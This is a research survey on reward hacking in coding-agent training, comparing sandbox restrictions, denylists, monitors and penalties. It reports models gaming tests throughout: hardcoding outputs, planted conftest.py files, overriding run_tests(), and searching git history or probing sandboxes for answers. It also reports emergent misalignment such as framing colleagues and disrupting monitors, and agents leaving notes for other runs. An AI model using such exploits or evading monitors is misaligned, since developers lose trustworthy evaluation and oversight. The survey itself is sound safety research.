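Penalties suppressed the exploits about as well as repairs did. The runs differed more in how well the model learned to code. The detectors sometimes flagged honest programs, especially slow ones that ran out of time in the clean sandbox. The penalty run gave flagged programs zero reward, and the honest ones outnumbered the exploits by more than ten to one. False alarms had no such effect in the repair runs, because the system accepted a repair only if it made the flagged attempt fail while known good solutions still passed. No repair could do both when the flagged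 attempt was honest.

This is encouraging for capability restriction, but the test was unusually easy for the detectors because Lu and colleagues knew which loopholes the projects contained. In the Qwen3-Coder-Next case, agents found routes that the developers hadn't expected. A penalty would probably work less well there, because an undetected exploit keeps its full reward. It wouldn't trigger a repair either, although an earlier repair might happen to have removed the access it needs.

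The experiment is also small. Lu and colleagues divided 20 runs among almost as many conditions, so their error estimates reflect differences between tasks rather than between repeated training runs. The model also wrote its changes in a single turn instead of working in a container for an hour, so it had fewer ways to interfere with the grader.

Lu and colleagues also tried repairing the environments only before training. When the repairing model worked on each project separately, it fixed only 9 of the 256, and exploits appeared in 37.19% of attempts, about the same as with no defence. Copying successful repairs to similar projects protected 192 and reduced the rate to 0.05%. The other 64 projects still had loopholes, but cheating did not spread. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that an exploit spreads only if it earns enough rewards per step, and it suggests that a developer may not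 need to secure every environment.

Another 32 projects already had isolated graders, read-only tests and no stray files, but each had only two or three simple test cases. In one, the expected answer for both tested inputs was 1, so the model wrote a function that returned 1 for every input of that form. Tighter access restrictions fixed none of these projects. When the system generated new inputs, compared the answers from different attempts and added tests where they differed, the rate of exploits fell from 22.3% to 2.1% in training runs of 60 steps.

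## What does each defence cost?

Both defences can reject honest attempts, and both can make training less like the work an agent will do later. They also use compute and engineers' time. With capability restriction, somebody must also decide how much access each task needs.

### Lost honest work

A denylist discards honest work when a rule matches something harmless. Broad rules do this often. Only 5.7% of the attempts that FrogNano's rules flagged were reward hacking. In *The Verification Horizon*, agents searched the repository's history in 21% of training attempts, and 57% of those attempts passed. A rule that gave all of them zero reward would have discarded a fifth of all passing attempts, even though most of these agents probably couldn't have found the fix in the history, because the Qwen Team had already deleted the later commits.

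The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. If it blocks the command and explains why, as the Qwen3-Coder-Next blocker does, an honest agent loses a turn and tries something else. If it sets the reward to zero, the agent loses credit for the whole attempt, and the training update makes that kind of honest work less likely. This was the problem in Lu and colleagues' penalty run.

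Penalties don't always do this much harm. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares three ways to suppress reward hacking when training a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning in a small test environment. All three held the hacking rate below 20%, but only penalties for detected hacks preserved the model's honest performance. The environment measures the true reward separately from the test result, so the penalties probably hit few honest attempts.

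Capability restriction makes honest attempts fail when it withholds something the agent needs. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with SplitBench, a strict grading framework, using tasks converted from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects. The agent's code runs in a fresh container that never holds the expected answers. A trusted program outside the container sends the code inputs and checks its outputs, much like the separate parser process in the manifest. The agent can reach only the sites its task allows, can't use its provider's web search, and loses any software it installed outside the task's own files.

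Two agents attempted each converted task twice with the original grader and twice with SplitBench. Together they passed 525 of 718 attempts with the original and 517 of 718 with SplitBench, a difference that could easily be chance. SplitBench also did not grade seven attempts because they contained symbolic links. Links can be unsafe to copy, as the months.json example showed, but these came from agents doing ordinary work.

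Some losses are avoidable. Du and colleagues and Cursor both reduce the repository's history to a single commit, so an honest agent can't look up when a line changed or why. For *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi removed only what came after the starting commit. Ordinary history searches still work, but the clean-up takes more care. Documentation is harder to preserve, because the site with the manual may also host the fix. A developer can put a copy of the manual in the container, but has to guess which pages an agent will want.

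### Realism

An agent trained without a network or a project history gets no practice using them. If `git log` always returns one commit, running it never helps an attempt to pass, so training reinforces it only by accident. An agent working in a ten-year-old codebase would need the habit of checking the history. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much skill agents lose this way, so the argument relies on how training works in general.

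*The Verification Horizon* argues more broadly that developers rewrite tasks to suit their graders and drop those that are hard to grade automatically, which opens a systematic gap between training and real work. SplitBench shows how this can happen. Of 202 tasks, 22 didn't convert, 14 of them because of the design itself. Some of those 14 required a running service, and others set a speed target. A training set built this way would teach an agent little about either kind of task.

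The Qwen Team tried to close the gap between sandboxed training and real use by training on feedback from engineers' real conversations with a coding assistant, and the score on one private benchmark rose by 13.3 percentage points. The increase suggests that sandboxed training had left something out, but it doesn't show that the missing network access or history caused the gap.

Cursor thinks restriction suits some tasks but spoils others. Jain writes that when a test is meant to measure how well agents use the context of a real codebase, "broad access may be part of the task". Access becomes a problem when it changes what the score measures, as it does when the task is an old public bug with a published fix.

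Developers can therefore change the tasks instead of the access. If the code is private or the task is newly written, there is no published fix to find, so the agent can use the web and the repository's history as it would at work. Cursor prefers such tasks and draws its own benchmark, CursorBench, from non-public repositories. This approach works well against solution leakage, but suitable tasks are hard to find in large numbers. Du and colleagues started with 36,884 candidate tasks and kept 2,699 after screening, and few developers are likely to have private code on that scale.

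An open network can still do harm when the tasks are private. Houlamy and colleagues report that agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations used shared credentials for a package mirror to build a message board, where they left notes for other runs. An agent in training could pass on an answer in the same way, since eight or sixteen attempts at a task may run side by side.

### Engineering and computing

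A denylist rule may take minutes to write, but the list needs upkeep. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reviews its list of suspicious patterns after every training interval. It samples new attempts, favouring those that passed or set off the monitor, and uses a model to inspect them for shortcuts the list doesn't cover. The team adds recurring shortcuts to the list as new patterns. This work continues as long as the agent keeps finding new exploits.

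Capability restriction moves more of the work to before training. Its running cost looks small, to judge from Du and colleagues' timings of 3,699 training attempts:

| Stage | Mean | Median | Slowest 1% took at least | Share of mean time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Setting up the sandbox | 21.6 s | 7.7 s | 275 s | 2.3% |
| The agent's own work | 840.5 s | 708.4 s | 2,801 s | 91.3% |
| Grading | 35.9 s | 4.1 s | 929 s | 3.9% |
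| Whole attempt, including other steps | 920.4 s | 770.0 s | 3,189 s | 100% |

Du and colleagues grade in the agent's own sandbox, so these figures don't include the time to set up a second container. If that took as long as setting up the first, it would lengthen the average attempt by about 2.3%. A time limit on grading could save more time than a second container would add, because one in a hundred gradings took over 15 minutes, while half finished in about four seconds.

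Preparing environments in advance typically made sandbox setup about 33 times faster. The median setup time was 36.2 seconds when the system built the sandbox from instructions and 1.04 seconds when it used a prebuilt image. Packaging the grading tools into the image saved no time, as grading took 3.81 seconds with the packaged tools and 2.72 seconds without them. Du and colleagues kept the packaging because grading then doesn't depend on the state of the network. They caution that the speed-ups are specific to their deployment.

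Engineers' time is probably the larger expense, because the second container has to match the conditions the task assumes. *Sandman* (2026) describes a sandbox service for training that runs each test suite in a separate grading environment. Before grading, a probe compares the network access, memory limit, user account, time zone and several other settings with a declared list. Without this check, a correct date parser might fail because the grading container uses a different time zone. The developers also maintain a small denylist of test-configuration files, which the service leaves out of the agent's patch because an earlier agent had used a conftest.py to bypass the tests.

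Rewriting the graders costs more. Houlamy and colleagues had one agent convert each task and a second agent, running the same model, check the result for flaws. At public prices, the 180 conversions would have cost about $3,000, or $17 each on average, and the median task took almost two hours of agent time. At that rate, converting Du and colleagues' 2,699 tasks would cost about $45,000. The review is worth its cost, since the reviewers found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions, including security problems in 67.

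Effort also limited how far the separation went. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, the grader still relies on the project's own test runner to report the results of regression tests, which check that old features still work. A task can have thousands of these tests, and converting each by hand would have taken a lot of work. A submission could forge those results, but not the results for the feature it was supposed to add.

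Zeng and colleagues' automatic separation and repair was much cheaper, at $1.45 to $4.42 per task depending on the benchmark, but it seems to give less protection. When attackers could read the grading code, they passed without solving the task in 25% of completed attempts on SplitBench, compared with 63% for the strongest attacker on Zeng and colleagues' repaired Terminal-Bench tasks. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed.

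### Who decides the minimum access?

Working out an agent's minimum access is easier in training than in the cases Christodorescu and colleagues describe, because developers usually have a reference solution. Zeng and colleagues' system bases the output specification on the files this solution changes. It leaves out noise such as temporary files and changes from installing packages, and adds any output paths that appear in the tests. It then checks that a model with access to the reference solution can still pass the task.

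The first list is broad because a reference solution shows only one way to do the task, and another honest agent may put its code in different files. But a broad list also lets planted files through, as in the Astropy task.

Each time the list is narrowed, it needs to be tested with new honest attempts, because replaying old solutions can miss files that a legitimate solution needs. In one task, agents had to build a command-line program that classifies images. A repair cut the list to the expected outputs, and all 11 known good solutions still passed. Then a fresh agent wrote a launcher that depended on cli_tool.py, which wasn't on the list, and its solution failed. The system rejected the repair and added the file.

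File changes also don't show what the programmer read. A reference patch may depend on documentation or an old commit message without containing any trace of either, so someone has to decide separately whether the agent should have access to the network and the commit history.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes that agents in general use start with a small baseline of access and ask for more as needed, up to a limit set by their owner, rather than having their minimum access fixed in advance. Extra access is leased temporarily, and a separate ceiling forbids dangerous combinations of access. Each lease draws on a budget that refills over time. If the budget runs out, the system withdraws all access above the baseline. Before choosing an option, the agent sees how much of the budget it would use, and it can save some of the budget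 by giving access back early.

The price depends on how powerful the access is and how close the agent is to a forbidden combination:

cost per minute = closeness × sum of (power × repetition)

Power is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Repetition starts at 1 and rises with recent requests. Closeness is 1 / (1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. One forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for changing or contacting the outside world.

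In Parkinson and colleagues' example, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It has already read public bug reports, which count as untrusted input, so φ is 1/3 and closeness is 1.5. Reading the code costs 1.5 units a minute. Write access would add the outside channel, which raises closeness to 3, so reading and writing together would cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12. The agent reads for six minutes and then holds both kinds of access for six more, at about 14 units a minute because it has made a second request:

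6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units

Asking for both at the start, for 20 minutes, would have cost 240.

These numbers come from a simulation that only illustrates the idea, and we don't yet know whether models would respond to such prices. The scheme would also leave a training developer with much of the same work, because someone must still set the baseline, limit and ceiling, and label the sensitive resources. Leases do little against solution leakage, because an agent can copy a fix in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues themselves recommend the ceiling, or approval for each use, where misuse can't be undone.

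### Choosing for three tasks

In a single-function puzzle, the agent writes one function, such as a parser for Roman numerals. It needs Python and a text editor, but no network or project history, and its output is one file. Capability restriction takes almost no work here because a developer can write one policy for thousands of such puzzles, and it blocks nothing the agent needs. A denylist would add false alarms and upkeep for little benefit. The grader should run the function in a separate process, and it should use inputs the agent hasn't seen because neither defence stops an agent from hardcoding answers to known tests.

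For the date-parsing bug in a real project, restriction should still prevent most exploits. The developer can keep only the history up to the starting commit, install packages from an older snapshot, and hold the graded tests in a second container. But honest fixes vary, so the output specification probably has to include the whole source folder, and a conftest.py could be transferred with it. If pytest also has to import the project, a short denylist of configuration files is worth the false alarms. The developer should leave those files out of the transfer and grade the rest, because giving the whole attempt a zero would penalize agents that had honest reasons to create them.

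Some open-ended tasks need the web. An agent that has to find out why a service broke after an upgrade and move it to a suitable replacement library may need current manuals, bug reports and forum posts, and nobody can list the useful sites beforehand. Cutting off the web would remove much of the task. The developer can still keep the grader, the reward file and any shared credentials out of reach, because no honest solution needs them. For the web itself, it is better to use a private or new task with no published answer, block known leaks with a denylist, and log every request. If a rule can also match ordinary browsing, a match should send the attempt for review before anyone changes its reward.

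## Does removing the opportunity change what the model learns?

A developer usually wants both a reward that the agent can't earn with an exploit and a model that doesn't try exploits. Access restrictions directly serve only the first goal. The model's habits matter more after training, when it works in users' repositories, where it can often edit the tests and there is probably no separate grader.

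A perfect sandbox could even hide whether a model aims to write correct code or to get reward. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. If fixing the bug is the only way to get the reward, a reward-seeking model fixes the bug, just as a model that aims to write correct code does. Both get the same scores and the same updates. They would behave differently only where the grader could be fooled.

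### What happens to an exploit that earns nothing

If an exploit never earns a reward, training doesn't reinforce it. A model that doesn't already try the exploit when training starts is therefore unlikely to learn to do so in a well-restricted sandbox.

The effect on a model that already has the habit is less clear, because the update applies to whole attempts. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the date-parsing bug in a sandbox that contains no published fix. In four of them, it searches for a fix before working on the bug. If two of these four attempts pass, and two of the other four do too, each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The advantages of the four searching attempts add up to zero, so on balance the update doesn't discourage searching.

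If only one searching attempt passes, compared with three of the others, the totals are −2 and +2, and the habit should start to fade. Roughly speaking, for attempts at the same task:

push on the habit ∝ pass rate with the habit − pass rate without it

Useless searches will therefore become less common only if they hurt the agent's results, for example by using up turns it needed to fix the bug. That effect may be small. In the Qwen Team's training data, attempts that searched the history passed only slightly less often than average, although that comparison mixes different tasks and includes legitimate searches.

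Hard tasks make this worse, because the update does not change the model's habit of searching for exploits when all eight attempts fail. Agents seem to search for exploits mostly when they are stuck, so many of their useless searches may happen on tasks the model learns nothing from.

### Agents that search where there is nothing to find

*Coding or Cheating?* tested how already trained models behave when they can't access the answer. Its 20 tasks come from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The agents worked in containers with no network connection and no later Git history. They could read files and propose a fix but couldn't change anything. Eight models, including versions of DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax, attempted each task three times. Claude Opus 4.8 served as a baseline.

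Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway. The paper sorts these attempts into three tiers of severity:

- **Low:** The agent looks for commits made after the task's starting point, or tries to download the fix from the original project.
- **High:** It reads Git's internal storage to recover commits that no branch or tag points to.
- **Critical:** It searches the rest of the file system for a newer copy of the source code or the hidden tests, or probes the limits of the sandbox.

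The models usually made an honest attempt first and started searching when they got stuck. On every task but two, at least one of the eight models tried this. Those two tasks were trivial, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a missing file-type label.

In one run, GLM-5.3 Flash had to fix a bug in a video decoder. It recalled that FFmpeg's developers had already fixed the bug and tried to download their code. When that failed, it checked whether the connection was down, then looked for later commits in the repository. Finally it worked out a fix from the code it had, so the sandbox served its purpose. But if this had been a training attempt and the fix had passed, the update would have reinforced the failed download along with the legitimate work.

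The counts probably overstate the problem somewhat. The critical tier includes commands that programmers routinely use to list installed packages and libraries. The paper accepts that these were reasonable in a task about a broken build, and they may also have been reasonable in another task about a package's dependencies. The agents also couldn't run experiments on the code, which may have made searching more attractive than usual.

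*Coding or Cheating?* argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. This is plausible and fits Thaman's finding that DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited its environment far more often than a sibling model with less reinforcement learning. But the paper includes no training experiments and doesn't compare versions of a model from before and after such training. Models may also have learned to look up existing fixes by training on text by programmers, who do this for good reasons. The paper also leaves out the GPT and Qwen families, so its claim about "nearly every model" covers only part of the field.

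Opus 4.8 did nothing that the paper counts as hacking, and the paper concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. But in Cursor's audit, where the web and the Git history were open, the same model retrieved the known fix in most of its successful attempts. The two tests differ in other ways too, but this may be because Opus searches mainly when a fix appears to be available. If so, a lack of suspicious commands in a restricted sandbox doesn't show that the model has lost its tendency to search for fixes.

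### Habits from earlier training

Models can also pick up exploits before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code*, a model has to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, but it can also edit the file that checks the answer. *Countdown-Code* first fine-tuned several models on about 15,600 examples written by o4-mini. The dataset kept every example that passed the tests, and about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating.

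After this fine-tuning, the models hardly ever cheated. When the researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning in the same exploitable environment, several began to cheat within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B reached a cheating rate of 96%, although it hadn't learned to cheat from reinforcement learning without the examples. Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on the same examples and stayed close to zero, so the effect depends on the model.

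A habit can therefore be almost invisible until something rewards it. A restricted sandbox would presumably have kept these models from cheating during training, but the study doesn't show whether it would have removed the habit or only left it unused. To find out, someone would have to train such a model in a secure environment and then test it in an exploitable one. The result also means that developers need reliable graders when they select examples for fine-tuning, because the cheating examples were selected for passing the tests.

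EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested whether a model that learns some exploits becomes more likely to use others. The researchers used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed grader. They fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13.

When the prompt asked them to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, though GPT-OSS also seems to have learned a general willingness to cheat.

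A developer who discovers 13 exploits halfway through a training run and blocks them may therefore have a model that is already readier to use a fourteenth. But the models in this test learned from worked examples, whereas an agent in training has to discover exploits for itself. When EleutherAI tried reinforcement learning on smaller Qwen models, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The problem descriptions also contained hints about the flaws, which most real tasks don't.

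### Does the damage spread beyond coding?

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to hack their graders also became deceptive and harmful in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. If this happens reliably, leaving exploits open during training could make a model broadly deceptive and harmful as well as teach it to cheat on tests.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models and tools. They trained Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion on hard programming-contest problems. They left open the three exploits described earlier (exiting early, returning an object that compares equal to everything, and adding a conftest.py). For comparison, they ran the same training with the exploits closed.

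In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway in most of the settings tested. In another version, the models had been trained on some 70,000 synthetic documents about the exploits, and the prompt didn't mention them. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The researchers then tested the models in situations unrelated to coding. The largest effects came from a scenario where the model could frame a human colleague for its own benefit and another where it could disrupt a planned system for monitoring AI models. The table shows how often a judge rated the response misaligned. The prompt-based rows show some of the most misaligned runs of that version, while the document-based rows cover every run that learned to hack.

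| Model | How it knew about the exploits | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | Documents | 15% | 15% |

In the prompt-based version, most models did worse on these scenarios than the same models trained with the exploits closed, but GPT-OSS 120B barely changed. In the document-based version, Olmo 32B's overall misalignment clearly rose. The evidence for Olmo 7B was weaker because the comparison model had also drifted a little. When the researchers accidentally combined the prompt with the documents, GPT-OSS 120B became less misaligned. Only the Olmo models learned to hack in both versions, and the wider effects varied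 a lot even among models that learned to hack.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer link between learning to hack and misalignment. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and a prompt that hinted at the available exploits. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. Models trained in a patched version of the environment also ended up less misaligned. This is direct evidence that removing the opportunity to hack can change more than what a model learns about tests, at least for this model.

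They also found that if the prompt told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, the model still learned to hack but didn't become broadly misaligned. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is useful where a developer can't close every exploit, but it doesn't stop the model from hacking the reward. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from it in their own runs.

At the other extreme, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained GPT-OSS 20B in coding environments that were all exploitable, and egregious misalignment stayed near zero. The model did learn to hack, as its hacking rate on problems that can be solved only by cheating rose from 3% to 38%. In a separate test of harmful actions at work, it behaved only slightly worse than before.

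The choice of model probably explains some of this disagreement. The studies also differ in how many exploits they left open, whether they described those exploits to the model, and how strictly they judged misalignment. The evidence doesn't yet justify expecting broad misalignment from every exploitable training environment. There is still reason to close exploits even where broad misalignment doesn't follow, because models in all three studies learned to use them.

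Before the hacking began, Khursheed and colleagues also trained some models to follow a set of rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. These models still learned to hack the coding tasks, and devoting about a quarter of the later training to questions about the rules made no difference. The earlier training still had some effect on short writing tasks, where these models cheated about half as often as the original model. But a developer can't count on good values to hold up in an environment that keeps rewarding hacking.

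### Leaving the loophole open and penalising its use

If removing the opportunity doesn't reliably remove the habit, a developer might leave the opportunity in place and train the model not to take it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small model, in a coding environment where the model could overwrite the tests. The interventions included inoculation prompting and penalties for hacks detected by a monitor. With the best interventions, hacking didn't rise significantly, and the model solved about as many problems as one trained without the loophole. But the results varied between training runs and got worse when the monitor made mistakes.

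*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a follow-up study, was less encouraging. Each experiment was repeated ten times. The model solved programming problems and knew that a function called `run_tests()` would check its answer. If it defined its own function with that name, its version replaced the real one. The two monitors were a language model that read the submission and a small classifier that read the trained model's internal activations.

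Penalties from either monitor failed to prevent hacking in most runs. The models were also far worse at honest programming than a model trained with the loophole closed. Wong and colleagues also tried screening, which leaves flagged attempts out of the update without penalising them. Models still learned to hack in some of those runs, and with the language-model monitor, screening was no better than a penalty.

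An artificial monitor did better. It knew the right answer but gave the wrong one at random in 10% of cases. The average rewards show why this worked. Code that runs earns 0.5, passing the tests earns 3, and the penalty is also 3. About 35% of honest attempts passed at the point when hacking usually took off. The average reward is then

hacking: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest work: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

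so honest work pays better. The balance depends on how hard the task is. If fewer than 20% of honest attempts passed, hacking would pay better even with this monitor. On easier problems, a hack also has less of an advantage over honest work. When Wong and colleagues trained without any monitor, all the runs on hard problems learned to hack, compared with 60% of those on the easiest set.

These experiments used one small model, which wrote its answers without reasoning first, and each environment had a single known loophole. Larger agents might respond better to penalties, or find more ways around them. Wong and colleagues conclude that monitoring "is not a substitute for careful environment design".

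### Known exploits as alarms

A developer who has restricted the agent's access can still use a list of known exploits. The list no longer has to protect the reward, so the developer can log every match and let the agent continue. A missed exploit does less damage because the access rules may still block it. False alarms are common, as FrogNano's developers found, but here they only take up a reviewer's time.

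An alarm is most urgent when the attempt goes on to pass. The agent may have solved the task honestly after a useless search, or it may have found a leak that the developer missed, so somebody should check which happened. If the agent found a leak, the developer can close it and discard the resulting reward.

Alarms also show how the habit changes over time. A high rate at the start of training suggests the model already had the habit, so the developer should look at the earlier training data. Xiaomi did something similar for its *MiMo-V2.6* models. After early experiments showed a tendency to hack, it turned the hacking cases into training examples and added them to a stage before reinforcement learning. Xiaomi doesn't report how much this helped by itself.

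Penalising every detector match, even when the exploit failed, can teach a model to avoid detection instead of giving up the exploit, so it is safer to keep routine matches out of the reward.

The rate can still be misleading if a model searches only where a search looks likely to succeed, as Opus 4.8 may do. To help detect this, EleutherAI proposes putting a few easily hackable problems, which it calls canaries, into an evaluation set, though it hasn't yet reported how well this works. The model isn't trained on its scores there, so successful hacks aren't reinforced. A developer could run the canaries regularly and compare the results with the alarms from the restricted sandbox. If the sandbox raises few alarms while the model exploits more canaries over time, the sandbox is protecting the reward, but the model is still becoming more inclined to hack.
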